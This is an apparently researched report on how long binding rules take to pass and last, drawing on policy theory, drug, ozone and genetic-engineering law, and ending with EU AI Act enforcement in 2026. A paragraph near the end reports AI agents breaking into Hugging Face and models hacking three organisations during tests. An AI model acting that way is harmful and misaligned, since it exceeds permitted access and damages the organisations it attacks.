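Evidence alone seldom changes policy core beliefs because people interpret it through the beliefs they already have. Two coalitions can read the same study and each find support for its own position. People also remember defeats more than victories, so they come to see their opponents as more powerful and malicious than they are. Sabatier and his colleagues called this the "devil shift". It draws allies closer and makes compromise look dangerous.

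### Five routes to major change

A policy change is major if it alters the policy core and minor if it alters only secondary matters. Rewording a cigarette warning would be minor, whereas giving the FDA authority over cigarettes was major. Researchers now recognise five routes to change:

- **External shock.** Something outside the subsystem changes, such as the economy or the party in power. The Iranian revolution of 1979 affected American rules on car pollution through the oil supply and the election of Ronald Reagan.
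- **Internal shock.** A disaster or scandal happens within the subsystem, such as an oil spill in oil policy. It makes the dominant coalition doubt its own policies and encourages its rivals.
- **Learning.** People change their beliefs lastingly because of experience or new information.
- **Negotiated agreement.** Coalitions that have fought for years settle because neither can accept things as they are and neither has a better place to take the dispute. Negotiation scholars call this a "hurting stalemate".
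- **Imposition from above.** A higher level of government orders the change.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith originally thought that major change within a subsystem required an external shock, unless a higher level of government imposed it. In 2007, Sabatier and Weible added internal shocks and negotiated agreements as other routes to major change. None of these routes guarantees a new policy. A shock may bring a weaker coalition public support or allies in office, but its members still have to use them.

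### Why researchers watch for ten years

Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, explicitly recommend that researchers study a policy over a decade or more, so they have time to see what a decision achieved, how opponents reacted and whether anyone learned from it. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, also describe the decade as a period of observation.

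A study of car safety limited to 1965 and 1966, for example, would cover Nader's book and the new law but miss the decade of advocacy that led to the law and the later fight over automatic crash protection.

The framework's long view owes much to Carol Weiss's 1977 work on the "enlightenment function" of social research. She argued that a single study seldom settles a decision, but research gradually changes how officials understand a problem. Sabatier built this idea into the framework, which he introduced in a 1988 article and which covers policymaking over periods of a decade or more. Wellstead (2017), in *Plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose?*, analysed 737 peer-reviewed publications that cite the article. If research has its effect as slowly as Weiss believed, someone who looked for that effect over only two years could wrongly conclude that there was none.

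Sabatier and Weible, citing Weiss, write that learning may take ten years or more. In the same passage they say that external shocks can bring rapid change, even in policy core beliefs. A law passed within months of a crisis is therefore not evidence against the framework.

Sabatier also made a claim about how long policies take. *Public Policy Models in Deep Time* (Barke and Gurley, 2014), a manuscript on how theories of policy handle time, quotes him as calling a decade "the minimum duration of most policy cycles". But his cycle begins when a problem emerges and ends when a programme has run long enough to be evaluated fairly. Congress could pass a law in the third year of the cycle, and researchers might still need seven more years to judge it.

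### How researchers have tested the framework

Matthew Zafonte and Sabatier studied American policy on car pollution from 1963 to 1989. They concluded that it was separate from air pollution policy in general, because cars had their own title in the Clean Air Act, their own large units within the federal and Californian agencies, and different lobbyists and researchers. They then analysed the content of public documents to identify people's beliefs. Sabatier and Weible cite the study for the point that a coalition in favour of regulation may reconsider the economic cost of strict controls during a recession. Weible and Nohrstedt list it among several studies that together found both stable coalitions and members who defected.

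Sabatier and Weible list 54 applications of the framework from 1998 to 2006, three of which concern tobacco. One covers smoking control in Japan, one covers policy in Quebec, and one covers rival coalitions working across countries.

Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, reviewed 161 applications of the framework from 2007 to 2014. An earlier review had found 80 from the previous two decades. The newer studies came from researchers in 25 countries and most often dealt with the environment or energy. Most used qualitative methods, which suit tracing a dispute over many years but make cases hard to compare.

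A companion article, *Policy Change* (2017), examined 148 policy processes described in 67 journal articles from the same years. The breakdown by route below comes second-hand from Knowt's *Policy Change*, a reader's notes on the article, which report 131 cases of change and 17 of no change.

| Route | Share of the 131 changes | Changes with this route alone |
|---|---|---|
| External events | 60% | 20 |
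| Learning | 56% | 16 |
| Negotiated agreement | 31% | 13 |
| Imposition from above | 15% | 2 |
| Internal events | 10% | 1 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 71 of the changes involved more than one route. Learning and external events occurred together in 46 cases, so slow learning and sudden shocks often contribute to the same change. For eight changes, researchers identified no route.

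Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected external events to accompany major change and learning to accompany minor change. The figures cited as support in the Knowt notes are very weak evidence for this. External events were present in 64 per cent of major changes, compared with 60 per cent of all changes, and learning was present in 60 per cent of minor changes, compared with 56 per cent of all changes.

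The sample has the same selection problem as the five fields. Policy changed in 89 per cent of these cases, whereas Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues found no change over several years on most of the Washington issues they followed. Researchers evidently prefer to write about policies that changed. The sample therefore can't show how often a shock or new evidence fails to change policy. The shares also don't show how many years each route took.

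### Which routes the five fields took

The waits of 10 to 48 years in the five fields do not divide neatly into slow learning and sudden shock.

Car safety comes closest to slow learning. Congress took more than two decades to accept that the car's design mattered as well as the driver. In the framework's terms, this was a change in the policy core, because it concerned the cause of the problem. The General Motors scandal was an internal shock, but it strengthened the law rather than producing it.

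Finance is the clearest case of policy change driven by shock, since all three of its regimes followed a crisis. The crises produced the votes to pass the laws, but much of the laws' content came from earlier learning, such as the state experience that went into the Securities Act.

For acid rain, the change of president and Senate leader after the 1988 election counts as an external event, and it probably mattered more than the official research programme. Learning had more influence on the choice of allowance trading as the method, which fits the framework's prediction that people change their minds more easily about means than about their core policy beliefs.

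Slow learning doesn't explain the timing of tobacco regulation well, because most Americans accepted the link between smoking and cancer decades before Congress let the FDA regulate cigarettes. Changes in who controlled Congress and the White House explain it better. The framework does help explain why Philip Morris came to support regulation while its rivals objected. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith proposed that organisations with a material interest can change their public position more freely than groups formed around a cause. A company can switch sides when its commercial interests change, even if its beliefs about smoking stay the same.

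European data protection looks most like a negotiated agreement. Once national regulators began blocking data transfers, the European Commission could no longer accept the existing arrangement, and governments agreed on common standards. The fit is imperfect because the framework's model of negotiation calls for consensus, and Britain abstained. For member states that still had no general data protection law, the directive was also a change imposed by a higher authority.

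### Do new subsystems behave differently?

In a mature subsystem, people have worked on the same issue for years and organisations have specialist units for it. Sabatier and Weible note that most subsystems in rich countries are mature, but that those for environmental and consumer protection were still young in the 1970s. A new subsystem may lack settled coalitions, so the usual predictions about coalitions may not hold.

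Ingold and colleagues tested this on three Swiss issues in a chapter of *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (edited by Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025). They looked for three signs that a subsystem is new: the issue has just reached the political agenda, there is little or no policy on it, and it is unclear which level of government should act.

The researchers surveyed 22 organisations about fracking for gas in the canton of Neuchâtel, 47 about food waste and 37 about bacteria that resist antibiotics. Each organisation ranked broad priorities, such as public health or economic efficiency, and rated specific policy measures. It also named the organisations it coordinated closely with. The researchers then grouped organisations with similar answers, once by priorities and once by measures. In a mature subsystem with settled coalitions, the two sets of groups should largely match.

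They did not match well on any of the three issues. On fracking, six left-wing and green organisations differed from the rest in their priorities, while four others differed from the rest by opposing a ban. Organisations also often coordinated with others that held different beliefs. On food waste, members of the smaller group by priorities reported 17 per cent of the possible links among themselves, but 25 per cent of the possible links to the larger group.

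This is good evidence that people in a new subsystem can agree on principles without agreeing on rules or working together. It is weaker evidence that new subsystems differ from mature ones, because the study did not include a mature subsystem, and some studies of mature subsystems have found similar mismatches. A single survey of each issue also can't show whether beliefs were shifting.

A new subsystem might produce a law sooner because opponents have had less time to organise, or later because supporters have also had less time. The evidence from the five fields is mixed. Car safety was a new cause, and its advocates won a durable law in ten years. Derivatives and computer databanks were also new issues, but Congress took 16 years to regulate derivatives dealers and still has not passed a general privacy law. The age of the subsystem probably matters less than how well organised the opponents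 are and whether they hold the posts that can stop a bill.

### Does any theory predict the date?

Barke and Gurley object that most theories of policy treat time as background. They distinguish "policy time", how long a problem lasts, from "political time", how long institutions pay attention to it. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, while Congress works to electoral and budget cycles. They credit the ACF for recommending a long view, but note that it deals with time mostly through the stability of coalitions and does not address conflicts between the two kinds of time.

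Weible and Nohrstedt, who both work with the framework, concede that how a coalition will exploit an opportunity is "largely unknown from a theoretical perspective". A researcher can therefore recognise a shock without knowing whether a law will follow in one year, in twenty or not at all.

In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Dowding considers the framework largely descriptive and most of its hypotheses trivial and poorly confirmed. Sabatier and Weible accept that some applications just identify the two sides of a dispute, but reply that the framework's purpose is to explain changes in belief and policy. They answer the complaint that the framework keeps changing by saying that they state hypotheses clearly enough to be proved wrong and then revise them.

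These revisions made the theory harder to refute. A single major change without a shock or an order from above would have contradicted the early claim about external shocks. The framework now allows five routes to change, in any combination, so a historian who knows the outcome can fit almost any law to the framework, including the laws in the five fields covered here.

Two rival theories do no better than the ACF at predicting dates, since all three explain the timing only after the event. In punctuated equilibrium theory, developed by Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, policies stay much the same for long periods because officials can attend to only a few issues at once. When their attention shifts, policy can change suddenly. Deposit insurance fits this pattern well, as 47 years of bills came before a sudden law. In John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, problems, proposed solutions and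 political conditions develop separately until they meet in a brief "window of opportunity". Acid rain fits that pattern, because the proposal for allowance trading was ready when a willing president took office. Barke and Gurley point out that Kingdon's examples usually cover a few years at most. The ACF is more useful for following the same opponents over decades, as tobacco requires.

### Is it too American?

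Many European and Canadian scholars have complained that the ACF assumes American conditions, with strong interest groups, weak parties and many places to contest a decision. In some European countries, governments settle policy with a few national business and labour bodies. Sabatier and Weible accepted that the early framework suited such systems poorly, and added two features of a political system that shape how coalitions behave: how much agreement a major change needs, and how open decision-making is to outsiders. Where a change needs wide agreement, as in Switzerland, coalitions have more reason to compromise and share information with opponents.

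Researchers have since used the framework widely outside the United States, which was the setting for only a minority of the applications that Pierce and colleagues reviewed. But most applications still concern rich democracies. *Policy Change in Comparative Contexts*, which introduces a special issue on the Philippines, China, India and Kenya, reports that Western Europe and North America account for most of them.

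The two added features also partly answer another criticism, that the framework pays too little attention to institutions. The institutions that most affect the length of a wait are often veto points, the stages at which someone can stop a bill. The United States has many, including the committees and Senate procedures that stopped acid rain and tobacco bills. In Britain, by contrast, a party with a majority in Parliament can usually pass the laws it wants, even if it won well under half the vote.

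Sabatier and Weible admit that their account of institutions needs more work, especially within subsystems. Counting veto points would not be enough to predict when a law will pass, since the United States took 10 years to pass a car safety law and 48 to pass a tobacco law under the same institutions. Veto points can also protect a law once it has passed. For example, the Senate never voted on the House's 2017 bill against Dodd-Frank.

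## When have binding rules come quickly, and did they last?

In October 1962 Congress tightened the law on medicines, less than three months after Americans learned they had narrowly escaped a drug that caused birth defects. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two years after British scientists reported a hole in it. Both measures have lasted, but people had been working on them well before each crisis. Genetic engineering got safety rules within three years of the first alarm, without any disaster, but the rules did not bind private firms.

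### Medicines: three months or three years

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he thought patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kefauver introduced a bill in April 1961, and by June 1962 a Senate committee had weakened much of it.

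Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, had meanwhile caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, as *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, found the safety evidence too anecdotal and refused to approve it. *The Washington Post* told her story on 15 July 1962. Americans learned that the company seeking approval had already sent the drug to 1,200 doctors and about 20,000 patients had taken it in what was supposed to be a trial. The FDA links 17 American cases of birth defects to the drug.

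Kefauver revived his bill with new provisions that the FDA had drafted. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. That was 87 days after the newspaper story, 18 months after the first bill and 34 months after the hearings began.

Under the new law, a company had to get FDA approval before selling a drug and prove through well-controlled studies that the drug was effective. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative and which Kelsey had stopped under the old law. The scandal produced the votes for a proposal that was mostly about other problems. FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* likewise traces the law's content largely to Kefauver's hearings and its passage to the thalidomide near-disaster.

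Manufacturers went to court when the FDA applied the effectiveness test to drugs it had approved before 1962, but the Supreme Court sided with the agency in 1973. Congress has since made approvals quicker and more flexible without dropping the test, so the law counts as durable.

Congress was also strengthening existing drug regulation. It had passed the first federal drug law in 1906 and another in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. The requirement to prove that drugs work therefore came 56 years after the first federal rule, longer than the 44 years between tobacco's first rule and its durable law.

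### The ozone layer: two years or thirteen

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. These gases are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃) and with a free oxygen atom (O):

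Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, petitioned for a ban on CFC spray cans that November. Oregon passed one in 1975, and federal agencies banned most such sprays in 1978, only four years after the hypothesis. Makers of deodorant and hairspray could switch to other propellants or to pumps, which were often cheaper. Refrigeration and electronics had no easy alternative, and regulation of those uses stalled. The Environmental Protection Agency considered wider limits in 1980, but the Reagan administration did not pursue them. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for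 substitutes at about the same time.

International talks were also slow. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed limits on CFCs in 1983, but the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments only to research and cooperation. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

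The protocol came 28 months after the discovery of the hole and 13 years after Molina and Rowland's article. It is unclear how much the hole contributed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates left it out of the talks because nobody had yet established its cause. Research flights over Antarctica produced the decisive measurements only as the talks were ending. But the hole kept the public interested and made further delay look reckless.

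A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had to win over or defeat only a small number of opponents. These companies could also hope to profit from the change. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes would cost more, and customers would not pay extra while CFCs remained cheap and legal. American producers had another reason to want a treaty, since they feared Congress would restrict them but not their foreign competitors. Their trade group endorsed international limits in September 1986.

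Substitutes for use in sprays already existed, which made the early bans cheap. Those for refrigerators had mostly yet to be developed in 1987, and companies developed them because the protocol made it worthwhile. A government that waits for finished substitutes may wait a long time, because firms have little reason to finish them until they expect a limit.

The Montreal Protocol binds governments, so American producers faced a legal limit only when the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule in August 1988. Governments have since tightened the protocol several times, replacing the original cut in CFC production with a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the reports.

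### Genetic engineering: guidelines without a law

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert it into bacteria, which copied it. Researchers at a conference that June worried that a common gut bacterium might carry genes from a tumour virus, and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments.

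About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed rooms, filtered air and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, three years after the 1973 conference vote.

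The guidelines were not binding rules in the sense used here. A university that ignored them could lose its federal grants, but a company without federal funding faced no penalty. Most companies said they would comply voluntarily. The first binding rule came in February 1977, when Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the precautions compulsory for everyone in the city.

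Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover private laboratories, but none passed. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, including some who had warned of the danger, because newer experiments suggested it was smaller than they had feared. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978.

NIH could move fast because it was setting conditions on its own grants, which took no vote in Congress, and because the people who would have to follow the guidelines had helped write them. But grant conditions did not bind private companies that took no NIH money, and if the early fears had been right, an accident at one of those companies would have been just as dangerous as one at a university.

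### What shortened the wait

| | Medicines | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text already written | Kefauver's bill | Drafts from the Vienna talks | Asilomar recommendations |
| Existing body to run it | FDA | National agencies, United Nations | NIH |
| Few organisations to persuade | No | Yes | Yes, since one agency funded much of the work |
| Substitutes | Not an issue | Ready for sprays, expected for other uses | Weakened bacteria |
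| Visible harm | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes, from 1985 | No |
| Time since first proposal | 34 months | 13 years | 3 years |
| Time since crisis | 3 months | 28 months | No crisis |
| Result | Durable law | Durable treaty | Guidelines only |

In all three cases, somebody had already written the text and there was a body that could put it into effect. The same was true of West Germany's 1983 limits on power plants. For the American car safety act of 1966, there were tested standards to copy, but a new agency was needed.

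A bill drafted in advance shortens the time between a crisis and a law, because lawmakers can vote before public attention fades. But a draft alone does not make a law quick, since Congress had deposit insurance bills before it for 47 years. Visible harm seems to matter most for turning guidelines into law. Recombinant DNA had every other advantage in the table, and Congress still did not regulate private laboratories.

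Because these cases are famous successes, we can't tell from them how often campaigns with the same advantages fail. But they show that the time between a crisis and a law is a poor measure of how long the law took to prepare.

### How long do laws survive?

Political scientists study how long laws last much as doctors study how long patients survive. They follow each law from enactment and estimate its "hazard", the chance that a law still intact at the start of a period will change during that period.

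The results depend heavily on what counts as a change. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. They found that restructuring and termination were common, and more likely when the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since enactment. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center that in this study a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between 60 and 66 per cent would last ten years unchanged. However, many of these programmes hand out grants, and a grant programme can end when Congress stops funding it. A duty on private firms stays in force until somebody removes it.

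Jordan Ragusa took David Mayhew's list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and searched a legal database for later acts that repealed any of their provisions. According to his summary, *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (LegBranch, 2010), the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after enactment and then falls steadily. The risk is 25 per cent lower under divided party control of government, and 20 per cent lower while the party that passed the law still holds at least one chamber.

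Ragusa used these results to forecast whether the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, would be repealed in part. He estimated that if Republicans won only the House in 2010, there was a 52 per cent chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision. Republicans won only the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a minor tax-reporting duty. The law's main parts survived a much larger repeal effort in 2017. The law was therefore partly undone within 13 months by Ragusa's measure, but it lasted by the durability test used for the five fields.

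Researchers disagree about whether divided government produces lasting laws. Ragusa found that it does, over a long enough period. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied when Congress amends significant laws and found that those passed by diverse coalitions are less durable. In their later project report, on Grantome, they conclude that laws passed under divided government are amended sooner.

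Both findings can be true, because an amendment may strengthen a law. The 1962 drug law was an amendment, so this kind of count would record it as the end of the original 1938 bargain, even though it gave the FDA more power. When opponents write a law together, it may need frequent adjustment, but neither side may want to repeal it.

Repeals of whole laws are rare. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead counted 89 major ones between 1877 and 2012, fewer than one a year. Ragusa explains in *Undoing Past Policies* that a new bill can attract votes by adding something for each doubtful member, while a repeal offers little except a return to the old policy. The people who benefit from a law also organise to defend it. He expected this to protect the clean energy subsidies in a 2022 law, which brought money to many Republican districts. But Congress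 cut many of them back in July 2025, when the law was not yet three years old, which is consistent with his finding that young laws are vulnerable.

None of these studies compares laws passed soon after a crisis with laws passed more slowly. The closest, *The roots of legislative durability* (Whyman, 2016), traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The longest-lived provisions had usually gone through lengthy deliberation and several committees, and Congress had voted on them before the last moments of a session. This suggests that haste makes laws less durable, although lawmakers may also deliberate longest over laws they expect to last.

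The 1962 drug law is hard to classify under Whyman's result because Congress approved it in the final days of its session, but after almost three years of hearings and drafts. If deliberation makes laws last, a quick vote after a crisis may do little damage as long as the hearings and drafting came first. The public had no such preparation for the seat belt interlock requirement, which Congress ended little more than a year after the first cars with the device went on sale.

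Passing a law makes a large difference to whether the policy is in place a century later. *How long do policy changes matter* compares referendum proposals that barely passed with others that barely failed. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, since only a few votes separated them. A century later, just under 80 per cent of the narrow winners were in place, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrow losers. Many of the losers had passed at a later attempt, mostly within a few decades. The gap is too large to support the view that good ideas eventually win whatever happens at the first vote, although these were popular votes rather than acts of a legislature.

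### Why some reforms unravel

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) seeks to explain whether reforms last by examining what happens after they pass. It covers reforms that served the general public at the expense of organised interests. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, for example, removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. The taxpayers who gained were numerous and unorganised, and nothing stopped Congress from restoring the breaks one at a time, which it did. A 1996 law to phase out farm subsidies lasted about two years before Congress began sending farmers emergency payments.

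Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the reform lasted. Congress closed the agency that had set fares, so airlines that wanted the old system back had no agency to appeal to. New airlines entered the market, and established ones rebuilt their routes around the new rules. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the arrangements that protected its opponents and leads other groups to make investments that depend on it.

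The same mechanism probably helped two of the fast cases. After 1987, chemical companies spent heavily on substitutes for CFCs, and a return to cheap CFCs would have ruined those investments. Large drug companies built research departments that could run the trials the 1962 law demanded, which smaller competitors found harder to afford. Neither effect depends on how quickly the law passed. Patashnik's *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration* concludes that lawmakers should think about how to make a law last while they are still designing it.

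### Romano and Coffee on laws made in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the problem with crisis laws is that they last. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed in July 2002, eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and five weeks after the telephone company WorldCom admitted that its accounts were false. In a 2005 article on what she called "quack corporate governance", she compared the act's main rules for company boards and auditors with the research available at the time. One rule stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, although most studies had found no sign that such services made audits worse.

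Romano argued that Congress took these rules from advocates who had promoted them for years and had them ready when the crisis came. On this view, having a text ready helps lawmakers act quickly, but they may adopt it without asking whether it fits the problem. They also know least about a crisis just after it happens, and any mistakes are hard to correct because a new law has to pass the same veto points. She therefore proposed that financial laws passed after a crisis include sunset clauses, so that they expire after a set number of years unless Congress renews them, and that regulators have the power to grant exemptions.

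John Coffee of Columbia Law School argued in a 2012 article on the political economy of Dodd-Frank that waiting for calmer deliberation would usually mean passing nothing. Investors are numerous and each has little at stake, while banks are few and well organised, so the banks win unless a crisis makes voters angry enough to overcome them. Once the anger fades, the industry lobbies for exemptions and weaker enforcement, so regulation rises and falls in what Coffee called a "regulatory sine curve". In his view, a sunset clause would make this worse, because opponents could end the rules just by blocking the vote to renew them.

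The federal ban on assault weapons shows that his fear is realistic. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit and did not renew it, so it expired in 2004 without opponents having to win a repeal vote.

Much of the other evidence fits both arguments. Sarbanes-Oxley required outside auditors to check companies' internal financial controls, which proved expensive. Congress permanently exempted smaller companies in 2010, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed ones for up to five years. Romano could call these exemptions the late correction of a mistake, and Coffee could call them erosion. The rule's age can't settle which description is right, because that depends on whether the audits prevented enough fraud to justify their cost.

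Similarly, the 1962 drug law has lasted sixty years, but that does not settle the dispute over its effects. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the American market by more than half, with little gain in quality. Other researchers pointed out that the number had started to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries.

Romano argues convincingly that lawmakers should revisit laws they pass in a hurry, but her remedy depends on the legislature acting when the deadline comes. The Montreal Protocol instead requires governments to review its limits at least every four years in light of new scientific assessments, and the existing limits stay in force in the meantime.

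## How far has AI regulation come by the same dates?

The EU adopted a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024 and has been able to fine developers of the most powerful models since August 2026. The US Congress has passed no comparable law. California has regulated the largest developers since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. It is too early to be sure that any of these laws will last.

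### When did the campaign begin?

Some campaigners for AI rules worry mainly about unfair decisions by software already in use, such as programs that rank job applicants. Others worry about catastrophes from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which might escape their developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Because these harms differ, the two campaigns can have different dates.

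The earliest candidate for the advocacy date is January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter on AI. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) cites the letter as an example of concern about long-term risks and the need for careful governance. But the letter mainly called for more research on safe and beneficial AI. The tobacco count also begins with a letter that did not call for binding rules, though that one did call on a president to act. The 2015 letter works better as a warning date, because thousands of people signed it, many of them AI researchers. Like Westin's book on privacy, it relied more on prediction than on recorded harm.

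In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on robots and AI. The Parliament wanted rules on who pays when a robot causes damage, a register of advanced robots and a European agency to advise on robots and AI. The data protection count starts with the Parliament's first call for a law, so the EU's AI count should start in 2017 for consistency.

For frontier models in the United States, 2023 is a better starting year. That March, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months, and governments to step in if they refused. It also asked for regulators, audits and liability for harm. In May, hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was more famous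 but did not propose any particular rule.

The EU's AI Act came nine years after the 2015 letter, seven years after the Parliament's resolution and one year after the 2023 statements.

The date of the first AI rule depends on whether hiring laws count. Illinois passed a law in 2019 that made employers get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse video interviews, but it set no penalty. A New York City law from December 2021 requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias every year, with fines of up to $1,500 for a violation. The New York law is a binding rule on AI, but it cannot be the first rule on frontier models because it does nothing about catastrophic risk and binds employers rather than developers, much as smoke-free laws bound restaurants rather than cigarette makers.

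### The European AI Act

In April 2018 the European Commission published an AI strategy that promised research money and a suitable legal framework. It proposed the AI Act three years later. The proposal banned a few uses and set strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), national governments and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act became law in mid-2024, six years after the strategy.

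The EU AI Act's duties apply in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned companies from practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour or reading employees' emotions at work. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the harms the Commission has in mind.

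For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office to do this work.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code but Meta did not. Meta still has to obey the Act.

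The AI Office used its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents developers and probably saw the requests. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material.

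In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what had changed since. In an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, campaigners and researchers asked for full enforcement of the Act, including evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check.

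In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that wanted early action, had told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months is a short time compared with data protection, where one case against Meta took a decade.

### The delay of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amendment that postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

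The main reason was a lack of technical standards. The Act requires a system to be accurate, for example, but doesn't specify which tests would prove it. A company that follows an approved standard can presume it meets the matching requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also blamed slow preparation by national governments, and concluded that the Act had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

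The delay has a lasting effect because most systems already on sale when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A developer now has until late 2027, instead of mid-2026, to launch a hiring tool that it can keep selling without meeting the new requirements.

Other parts of the amendment made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The amendment also gave the AI Office more power over some systems built on general-purpose models, including the power to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties for continuing violations (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

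Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendment mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that lawmakers postponed them without fixing them. Her view is plausible, since most of the standards are still unfinished. This time, however, lawmakers set fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready.

### California, New York and Illinois

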